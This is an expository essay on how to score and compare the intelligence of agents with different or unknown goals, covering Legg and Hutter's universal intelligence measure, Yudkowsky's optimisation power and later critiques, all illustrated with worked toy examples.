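# Comparing the intelligence of agents whose goals differ and are not known in advance

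## The problem: judging ability without knowing the goal

Researchers often define intelligence, in people or machines, as success at reaching goals. In a well-known version, Legg and Hutter (2007) define it in *Universal Intelligence* as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They arrived at this definition after reviewing more than 70 earlier ones (*On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). Comparing two agents on this definition is fairly easy when both want the same thing, as two chess players do. It is harder when they want different things, and harder still when the person comparing them doesn't know what either wants.

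Suppose one machine does whatever will lead to the most paperclips, and another does whatever will lead to the most staples. After a year, the paperclip machine has filled several warehouses with paperclips and made no staples. That doesn't make it stupid, since it was never trying to make staples. Anyone who scores every agent by one goal chosen in advance will misjudge agents that have other goals. Legg and Hutter point out that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Each agent therefore has to be scored by its own goal.

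Comparing the machines by something both could use, such as energy or money, may not avoid the need to know their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something substantial about its final goals. Legg and Hutter also keep goals in their definition of intelligence, arguing that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference.

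### The terms

A small game from Legg and Hutter illustrates much of the vocabulary. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. Each round uses new coins.

The player is an *agent*, a system that receives observations (how the coins landed) and chooses actions (the guesses). The score applies to the whole system, not to one part such as its knowledge of coins.

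A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, after any history of observations. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one for winning money, because exactly one head comes up half the time and no heads a quarter of the time. "Guess 1, but keep count and switch if the coins look biased" is a different policy, though the two may produce the same guesses for a whole evening. A policy includes what the agent would have done in situations that never came up, so an observer sees only part of it.

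An *outcome* is whatever the agent's actions lead to, such as going home with $7, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best, allowing ties, but doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Most players rank $7 above $6. But suppose one of them wants to lose, perhaps because the coins belong to her nephew. Her best policy is to guess 0 every time, which loses three rounds in four, and no policy loses more often. Someone who assumed the usual ranking would conclude that she plays badly, even though she plays perfectly by her own.

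The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for ordering outcomes by preference. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it must like C at least as much as A. Philosophers have disputed both conditions. It is questionable, for example, whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Anyone who scores an agent by how it ranks outcomes has to assume both conditions, or something close to them.

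A *utility function* goes further by assigning a number to each outcome. The agent acts to maximize the expected value of that number, which is its average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. A player whose utility is the number of dollars won would not trade a sure dollar for a round of the coin game, because a round with fair coins pays at most 50 cents on average.

The *default distribution* gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent had not acted on its preferences. It helps separate what the agent achieved from what would have happened anyway. A living room at 20 °C is decent evidence of a good thermostat in January, when the room would probably have been colder without one, but poor evidence in June. Whoever does the measuring partly decides what "had not acted" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows for beliefs about what happens if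 the agent does nothing, or if it takes some default action. These can lead to different outcomes, since a helmsman who lets go of the wheel may end up somewhere different from one who holds the last course. The default distribution is also the starting point for optimisation power, a score in bits that dates from 2008.

*Description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. A one-line program can print a million heads in a row, but a list of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. Similarly, the goal "make paperclips" has a shorter description than "make paperclips on weekdays and staples at weekends". The length of a goal's description matters because any behaviour fits some goal if goals can be arbitrarily complex.

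### What the numbers in a utility function mean

An agent's ranking of outcomes is a fact about the agent, but the numbers in its utility function are partly arbitrary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. To measure how far apart the three are for her, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her preferences determine that proportion, but we choose the values for Amsterdam and Cardiff. If we choose 0 and 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If we choose 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the numbers still describe the same preferences.

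We can check this by offering her a new choice between Bangkok for certain and a fair coin toss that sends her to Amsterdam or Cardiff. The value of the toss is the average of the two cities' values.

| Change to the numbers | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Coin toss | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | Bangkok |
| Doubled | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | Bangkok |
| 10 added | 10 | 10.75 | 11 | 10.5 | Bangkok |
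| Times 4, then 1 added | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Bangkok |
| Cubed | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.5 | The toss |

Doubling every number doubles both sides of the comparison, and adding 10 to every number raises both sides by 10, so neither changes this choice or any other she could be offered. Both changes also preserve the ratios between gaps, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states the principle that only ratios of differences in utility are real, and treats as suspect any measure of an agent's success that changes when someone rescales or shifts the numbers in this way.

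Cubing the utilities keeps the three cities in the same order, so the new numbers fit her ranking as well as the old ones did. But it lowers Bangkok's utility to 0.42, which changes what she does. A utility function therefore contains more information than a ranking, and the extra information affects an agent's choices only when they involve a gamble.

We can't judge an agent's ability from a utility of 5 alone. Five might be the best outcome available or the worst, depending on the utilities the agent assigns to the other outcomes.

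### Three questions

It helps to separate three questions. How far did the agent get toward its own goal? Can that be compared with how far another agent got toward a different goal? How can an observer find out what an agent's goal is?

If an agent's preferences are known, measuring how well it did is partly routine. One lists the outcomes it would have liked at least as much as the one it got, and works out how likely they were anyway. The details are still open to disagreement. Suppose an agent gets its second choice out of three. Intuitively, that should count for more if the second choice was nearly as good as the first than if it was barely better than the third, but a score based on the ranking alone is the same in both cases.

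Comparison across agents is harder because their utility functions have no shared unit. Suppose two people rank the three cities identically and both accept the lottery at odds of exactly 3/4. The first may love Cardiff while the second merely finds it the least bad of the three, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their preferences would look the same either way. Numbers can also suggest a difference where the preferences contain none. Suppose one agent gives its favourite outcome 100 and everything else 99, while another gives its favourite 100 and everything else 0. Success looks like a much bigger gain for the second agent. But subtracting 99 from all the first agent's numbers and dividing all the second agent's by 100 leaves both with 1 for the favourite and 0 for the rest, and neither change alters the preferences the numbers represent.

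People who test animals have long struggled to find out what an agent wants. A tester cannot explain to a rat what its goal is, so the tester rewards certain behaviour with food and hopes that the rat catches on. Legg and Hutter warn that this makes it difficult to distinguish solving the task from learning what the task is. A rat that fails in a maze may be bad at mazes, may not have worked out that it was supposed to get through, or may not be hungry. Legg and Hutter expect the same difficulty with machines, since a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions.

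Two bodies of work address these questions. One, starting in 2007, takes the preferences as given and studies how to score and compare agents. The other, starting in 2000, tries to infer the preferences from the same behaviour that shows the ability.

### A world with eight outcomes

Suppose a world has eight possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 8, each with a probability of 1/8 by default. An observer watches a system act, and the world ends up in outcome 5. The observer cannot judge how well the system did without knowing its goal.

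If 5 is the agent's favourite outcome, it did as well as anything could in this world. But if 5 is its least favourite, the same behaviour was a complete failure, and the agent would have done better by picking an outcome at random.

There are 40,320 ways to rank eight outcomes without ties, and outcome 5 takes each place, from best to worst, in 5,040 of them. Suppose a system produces outcome 5. An observer who starts with no idea how the system ranks the outcomes, and who does not assume that it is good at achieving its goal, has no more reason to think this outcome is the best for the system than the worst.

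Watching the system for longer may still not reveal its goal. Suppose the observer runs it ten times and gets outcome 5 every time. By default, that would happen in about one in a billion sets of ten runs, so she can dismiss chance as the explanation. The system may want 5 and be good at getting it. It may instead want to avoid 5 but have its model of the world backwards, so that every attempt to avoid 5 produces it. Or it may have no goal at all. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants heads adds nothing to saying that it always lands heads.

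If the observer knew that the system was competent, she could infer that it ranks 5 highly, and if she knew that it ranks 5 last, she could infer that it is incompetent. Without either fact, she has to infer both its goal and its competence from the same ten runs.

Yudkowsky suggests that the observer use some of her evidence to infer what the mind wants and some to infer how powerful it is, then combine the two to predict what happens next. The gain in accuracy has to outweigh the complexity added by supposing that there is a mind at all. He compares this to sending a message, an idea close to description length: a statement of what a mind wants and how capable it is should shorten the description of later events by more than the statement's own length. The system in the small world does poorly on that test so far, because "It wants 5 and is good at getting it" gives the same prediction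 for the eleventh run as the shorter statement "it always ends in 5".

To do better, the observer has to interfere. For example, she can block the usual route to 5 and see whether the system finds another. If it does, she can drop the idea that it is stuck. But a system that is trying to avoid 5 and reads its map upside down might well find the other route too.

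## 2007 and 2008: a shared reward, or each agent's own ranking

Legg and Hutter dealt with differing goals by giving every agent the same one. Their framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback. With each observation, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and every agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

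They considered building a goal into each agent instead, but then the agent could never pursue a different one. Reward is more flexible, and works like food in animal tests. A dog always wants the treat, and the tester decides whether the dog earns it by rolling over or by solving a puzzle.

### Universal intelligence, term by term

The measure gives each policy π a single number, Υ(π), where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon:

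Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that policy π earns in environment μ. Which of two agents earns more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Researchers usually settle this with a discount rate that gives later rewards less weight, but each rate would give a different measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so the weight given to early and late rewards is built into each environment.

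E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The set is large because intelligence is supposed to be broad. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

K(μ) is the description length of the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Simple ones get more because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four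 numbers and gives 58, but we regard 10 as the intelligent answer. With this weighting, agents that favour the simplest explanation do well on average.

Here is the sum for a made-up case with only three environments:

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
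| Υ | | | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment but still scores far lower. Legg and Hutter likewise place Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that learner earns some reward in a great many simple environments.

They also check that improvements to the basic learner raise its score. In one environment, the agent earns reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner misses this pattern, but a version that remembers its last two turns finds it. In another environment, a playground slide, the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing, and a much larger one for sliding down afterwards. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random climbs, while one that looks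 two rewards ahead climbs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition rather than a test, though one could approximate it by sampling environments.

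### An able agent that wants something else

In this framework the environment determines what earns reward, so the goal is part of the test rather than the agent. This works for agents that care about the reward, but not for the coin player who wants to lose for her nephew's sake. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1, always guessing 1 earns 0.5 a round on average, and guessing at random earns 0.33. Her policy of always guessing 0 earns 0.25, so she scores below someone who guesses at random.

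*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. Subtracting every reward from 1 turns a perfect maximiser of reward into a perfect minimiser, so the lowest possible score belongs to an agent as capable as AIXI with the opposite goal. Legg and Hutter say that an agent acting at random has the lowest intelligence, except for agents that are trying to do badly.

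The paperclip machine is a less extreme case. It earns reward only in environments that happen to reward making paperclips, so even a brilliant one could get a mediocre Υ.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the universe contains no reward signal for particular agents. When a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside the person. They say that a more accurate framework would separate the agent, the environment, and a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. For their purposes, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. Giving each agent its own separate goal system would let the coin player aim to lose, but an agent whose goal system always gave the maximum reward would then get a perfect score for doing nothing.

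### Whose description length?

Even for agents that all want reward, Υ depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine acts as the language for describing environments, so it affects the length of each description. Switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit constant could change the weight of one environment relative to another about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

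Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how large the effect can be if nothing restricts the choice of machine. For any environment, such as chess, one can design a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment and every other working program begins with a long run of zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half. If the run has eleven zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than a thousandth. An agent's score is almost exactly half of what it earns at chess, so Deep Blue is close to the most intelligent agent possible by this measure.

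Leike and Hutter apply the same kind of construction to AIXI. They take the first action of an AIXI built on an ordinary machine and describe an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, this AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

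Their other construction works through AIXI's own beliefs. For any computable policy, they describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If AIXI's universal machine gives this environment enough weight at the start, AIXI will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that departing wouldn't really end its rewards. If the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random. When the same sort of machine is used to define Υ, it can put almost any agent at the top. Leike and Hutter note that on some machines "do nothing" is within an arbitrarily small amount of the highest intelligence a policy can have.

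Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines imitate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short programs, but the reference machine would still have to be chosen, and the requirement may not exclude much. For example, a machine that can imitate the ordinary one with just 10 extra bits is enough to make AIXI stick to a policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

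So the objection is serious, though it doesn't show that two everyday programming languages would rank agents very differently. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to remove the dependence. He argues that it arises from treating the agent's mind as separate from the reality it acts in, with a machine interpreting between them. His version makes the agent part of that reality and replaces description length with a quantity he calls weakness, which reflects how many tasks a set of rules can complete.

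### What happens without a preference for simplicity

One response to the trouble with the weights is to treat all environments alike. Hibbard worked out the consequences using a finite version of the measure. Each of his environments is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. All machines with the same number of states get the same weight. He also requires that a machine never return to a state it has already been in.

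Under these assumptions every agent gets exactly the same score, the average of the possible rewards. A tiny case shows why. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and each direction pays 0 or 1. There are four possible environments:

| | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Going left earns 1 in two of the four, and so does going right. The move puts the environment in a new state, where left and right can again earn 0 or 1 in every combination, whatever they earned before, so nothing the agent learned on the first move helps with the second. For every environment in which a clever inference succeeds, there is another, identical up to that point, in which it fails. Hibbard calls this a no-free-lunch result, after a 1997 theorem by Wolpert and Macready that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite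 problems.

Hibbard defends the condition about states by arguing from the second law of thermodynamics that the physical universe never repeats its exact state either. He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future.

So a measure of this kind needs unequal weights, and whoever chooses the weights can decide the ranking. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length. He accepts that this biases the test toward worlds like ours. He also questions whether simple environments should count for most. Favoring short programs makes sense when explaining what the world is like, but in an intelligence test the environments are the questions, and longer programs make harder questions.

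*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without numerical scores. It treats each environment as a voter in an election between two agents, and each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. There are infinitely many environments, so the votes can't be counted in the usual way. Instead, a mathematical object called an ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments are winning blocs. If the environments are split into two groups, exactly one of the groups is a winning bloc. By Arrow's theorem on voting systems, such a rule would make one voter a dictator if there were finitely many voters, but it need not when there are infinitely many.

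This removes the weights, and the size of a win no longer matters, so earning 0.51 against 0.50 counts the same as earning 1 against 0. The comparisons are also consistent: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But there are many ultrafilters, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of the kind that has no dictator. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) also replaces numbers with broad classes, for programs that predict sequences. It sorts the programs by the growth rate of the running times of the opponents they can beat. For agents with different goals, Alexander's election has the same limitation as Υ, because environments still vote according to the reward they give. The woman who wants to lose her nephew's coins is therefore still ranked below agents that earn more reward.

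### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, scores an agent by its own ranking of outcomes. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Hardly any of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a car, let alone one as good as a Corolla. He proposes to score the car's designers by how small a fraction of the possible arrangements would be at least as good as the Corolla.

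To score an outcome, one lists every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high, including the outcome itself. One adds up their probabilities under the default distribution. Finally, one takes minus the logarithm to base 2, which is the number of times one has to halve 1 to get down to that total:

Optimisation power = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as preferred)

In the world with eight equally likely outcomes, the scores are as follows:

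| The agent got its | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2nd best | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

If the world ends up in outcome 5, an agent that ranks 5 first has exerted 3 bits of optimisation power, and one that ranks it last has exerted none. If an agent is indifferent between its two favourite outcomes, either one scores 2 bits, because an outcome at least that good had a 2/8 chance. An agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes always scores 0.

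The score uses only the ranking, so nobody has to choose numbers for the utilities or tell the agent what to pursue. We can score the paperclip machine by paperclips and the staple machine by staples. But the scorer needs to know each agent's ranking and the default distribution, and later writers have disputed how to choose that distribution. Targets of different sizes fit on the same scale, where 20 bits means hitting a target of about one in a million.

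A high score doesn't prove that anything was optimising. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the sum over all outcomes at least as good as the actual one to the p-value in statistics, and thinks it has the same weakness. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though the default chance of an outcome at least that good is only one in 1,024. The commenter is right about evidence, but if we already know that an agent was at work, the 10 bits still measure how far up its ranking it got.

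### From outcomes to plans

Scoring a single outcome gives credit for luck. Legg and Hutter use an example to argue for good assumptions over good results. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks yes or no about each in turn. Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so a sensible player says yes to the thirteenth too. But the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live, and so have a better outcome than the sensible player.

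*Optimization* remedies this by scoring the plan. We find the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's, and take minus log base 2 of that share. This requires a utility function and not just a ranking of outcomes, because a plan usually has several possible outcomes with different probabilities.

In ten rounds of the coin game with fair coins, a plan is a list of ten guesses, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 plans. For a player who wants to maximise her winnings, guessing 1 every time is the single best plan, so it is worth about 15.8 bits however the coins land. For a player who wants her nephew to keep as much as possible, the 1,024 lists containing only 0s and 2s are tied for best, so choosing one of them is worth about 5.8 bits. Both players have done as well as they could, but the player who wants to lose gets fewer bits because more plans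 are equally good for her.

The observer can only calculate expected utilities from her own probabilities, so she will underrate an agent that knows more than she does. For example, a player who has noticed that the coins are biased toward heads may guess 2 every time, which looks like a poor plan to an observer who thinks the coins are fair. According to Yudkowsky, the sign of this is that the agent keeps getting better results than the observer expected from its plans.

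### Why bits add up

Suppose an agent faces two separate worlds with eight outcomes each and gets its favourite in both. If the worlds are independent by default, the chance of that is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, which is 6 bits, 3 from each world. The bits add because probabilities of independent events multiply, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. This makes bits convenient for totalling what an agent has achieved across several tasks.

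The addition is exact only if "at least as good" means at least as good in each task separately. If the agent comes second in both worlds, the chance of coming first or second in both is 2/8 × 2/8 = 1/16, so the total is 4 bits. But if the agent cares only about the sum of its two places, a first and a third are as good as two seconds. Six of the 64 combinations are then at least as good as what it got, and the score drops to 3.4 bits. So even with independent tasks, the total can depend on how the agent's preferences combine them.

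Bits also don't measure how hard a task was. If an agent's favourite outcome is a string of 1,000 zeros and by default each digit is a coin toss, then printing that string is worth 1,000 bits, though any beginner could write the program. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly noted that finding the highest point in a landscape with many peaks seems to take more ability than climbing a single hill, even when the summit is an equally small part of both. Yudkowsky replied that the difference was one of effort, which depends on how the searcher works, and that he was measuring only the size of the target. He also separates this measure from how impressed people are. People may admire Deep Blue's programmers once, for writing the program, while the program has to find good moves again in every game.

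### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

"Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue, which can hit tiny targets on a chessboard but none anywhere else. The idea is close to Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", but Yudkowsky doesn't say how much each domain counts, as they do for environments. Adding up bits over every domain would again raise the question of which domains to include and how much each should count.

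The word "efficient" is relevant to an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who commented on the post that it wasn't yet clear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. For example, a billionaire might want a hospital in her home town and have one a few years later. That was very unlikely by default, so she scores many bits, but she may have done nothing cleverer than sign a cheque. Another commenter thought that wealth outsources intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying for the work of clever engineers. That explains where the bits come from, but we still shouldn't credit them to the buyer.

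Yudkowsky replied that he would deal with this in the next day's post and repeated that he wasn't equating intelligence with raw optimisation power in an arbitrary domain. That post appeared on 28 October 2008 and, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system. A nurse who got the same hospital built by writing letters would then score far higher than the billionaire, because she spent far less.

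He had already suggested this division in September. In *Optimization* he recalls an AI researcher who proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory and processing power, and objects that this counts the resources a system uses as achievements. He also calls evolution stupid by human standards. It has produced butterflies, which we can't build, but it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time. Tim Tyler, commenting on that post, argued that resources should also count because, if they don't, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything and keeps the best result.

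Legg and Hutter had rejected counting efficiency as part of intelligence a year earlier. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency matters a great deal to anyone building AI, but treat it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

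Dividing bits by resources also gives odd results. In the world with eight outcomes, suppose looking at an option uses one unit of resources. An agent that looks at all eight and takes the best gets 3 bits for 8 units, or 0.375 bits per unit. An agent that looks at one option at random and takes it gets 1.09 bits on average, by luck alone, for one unit. By this ratio, picking blindly is almost three times as intelligent as searching. This happens because each extra bit takes more resources than the last. Someone searching by trial and error needs about a thousand tries to get 10 bits and about a million to get 20, so the ratio falls as the search continues. Comparing agents that have the same amount of resources would avoid this problem.

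It would still leave open what belongs in the budget. One commenter on *Optimization* said that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could manage a wooden bicycle at best. His abilities are the same in both places. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he spoke of optimisation processes and not just optimisers, because it takes an economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power plant. That is a reasonable description of how power plants come about, but it makes it hard to score any one engineer.

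A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, identified a further problem for agents with different goals. Something is a resource to an agent only if the agent could have spent it on something else it wants, so what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goal. The commenter concludes that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. Suppose the paperclip machine wastes half its steel. It ends up with fewer paperclips, an outcome it ranks lower, so the waste has already reduced its score, and dividing by the steel would count the waste twice. Another agent, such as one that only wants to prove theorems, may not care about steel at all. Dividing both agents' scores by the steel they used would then penalize the second agent for using something it has no reason to save.

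## 2012 to 2023: what a score of optimisation should satisfy

Optimisation power can give odd answers even for a single agent whose preferences we know, and even if we ignore resources. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He saw nothing to fear in an AI's solution that was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Commenters replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, a single bit gets the agent to at least 0.99, and another hundred bits add almost nothing. That reply is fair, but it means we can't tell from the number of bits how much the agent gained.

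Another commenter repeated the complaint that bits don't measure how hard a task is. A pocket calculator can score as many bits for a subtraction as a machine scores for solving a logic problem with no known fast method.

Later that year, Armstrong noted that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't count this as a fault, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is. He was more concerned about a case from Tim Tyler, in which an agent has to print a whole number, wants it to be as small as possible, and so prints 0. Printing 0 scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty, though the task is no harder.

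His objection about gambles was more serious. In the world with eight equally likely outcomes, suppose an agent has an even chance of getting its best or its fourth-best outcome. These score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the gamble averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second-best outcome for certain. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion to the agent and the other seven are worth between 0 and 6, the gamble is vastly better than the certain outcome. But if the second-best outcome is instead worth ten trillion minus one, the certain outcome is vastly better. The ranking of the eight outcomes is the same in both cases, so the gamble and the certain outcome still score 2 bits each.

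Armstrong tried treating every gamble as a separate outcome. Getting the best outcome with certainty is then a single point among infinitely many gambles, so its default probability is zero and its score is infinite.

### Altair's rate of change

In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Alex Altair also wanted a score that uses the utilities. Suppose two agents reach outcomes of equal utility, and each had the same default chance of doing at least as well. They get the same number of bits. But if the first could have done only slightly better, while the second missed outcomes of enormous value, the first agent's result seems more impressive. If instead the second had avoided terrible outcomes that the first never faced, the second's result would seem more impressive.

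Altair looked at how expected utility changes from moment to moment. He had two main criteria. First, the score should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. Second, a constant positive score should mean that expected utility grows exponentially, because he thought optimisers naturally use what they gain to get better at gaining more.

The plain rate of change meets the first criterion but not the second, since a constant rate produces a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility produces exponential growth, but it gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative and falling, because a negative number divided by a negative number is positive. He therefore tentatively divided by the size of expected utility, ignoring its sign:

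Altair's score = rate of change of expected utility ÷ |expected utility|

Suppose an agent's expected utility is 100 and rising by 10 a year, so its score is 0.1. Adding 900 to all its utilities changes nothing about the agent or its preferences. But its expected utility is now 1,000, still rising by 10 a year, so its score drops to 0.01.

Altair saw the problem and suggested that zero might not be arbitrary. An agent with no resources can't do anything, so perhaps zero utility means having no resources. A commenter replied that he was confusing how good the world is for an agent with the resources the agent has for improving it. An agent with no resources might still live in a world it likes very much. The commenter preferred the plain rate of change, which stays the same when a constant is added to the utilities but doubles when they double. He or she also rejected the second criterion,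 arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if the optimiser is getting stronger.

A later forum question, *What is optimization power, formally?*, calls Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive, partly because a shift in expected utility doesn't show how a process got its power. Armstrong replied that optimisation power is a good informal concept, and a better one than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

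### Choosing the default

Altair also couldn't work out what "in the absence of an optimiser" should mean. It could mean that the optimiser's matter is gone, is present but not acting, or never existed. This is easier to picture for an AI in a box than for evolution or a forest fire. Armstrong found a related difficulty. A full description of an outcome includes whether the agent is in it, so "the room is messy and there is no robot" and "the room is messy and the robot is standing in it" are different outcomes. To compare worlds with and without the agent, we have to treat some such pairs as the same outcome and decide which differences to ignore.

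The simplest default makes every possible outcome equally likely. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed that this does not work in general. If the list of outcomes includes a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break, anyone who prefers those laws to continue gets an enormous score for doing nothing.

Another default is whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. A third is what would happen if it acted at random. One commenter on Altair's post proposed replacing an AI's output with random noise. If the AI acts on the world only through a network cable, every signal it could send gets the same probability. For a person, the equivalent signals are those the brain could send down the spinal cord. The commenter wanted to separate optimisation power from physical power, so that being paralysed or imprisoned doesn't make a person count as less intelligent.

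We can see the difference by scoring the same man on two evenings, one free and one in prison. Suppose there are 101 possible evenings, worth 0 to 100 to him. When he is free he has six options, worth 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. In prison he also has six, worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. He always chooses the best. Suppose also that if he did nothing while free, friends would drop in and make the evening just as good one time in 64. In prison, the evening would be as good as the one he chose half the time, whatever he did.

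| Default | Bits when free | Bits in prison |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 evenings equally likely | 6.66 | 0.07 |
| He does nothing | 6 | 1 |
| He picks one of his six options at random | 2.58 | 2.58 |

With the first two defaults, the score reflects his freedom as well as his judgment and is more useful for predicting what he will bring about. With the third, it reflects only his judgment, because it takes his circumstances as given.

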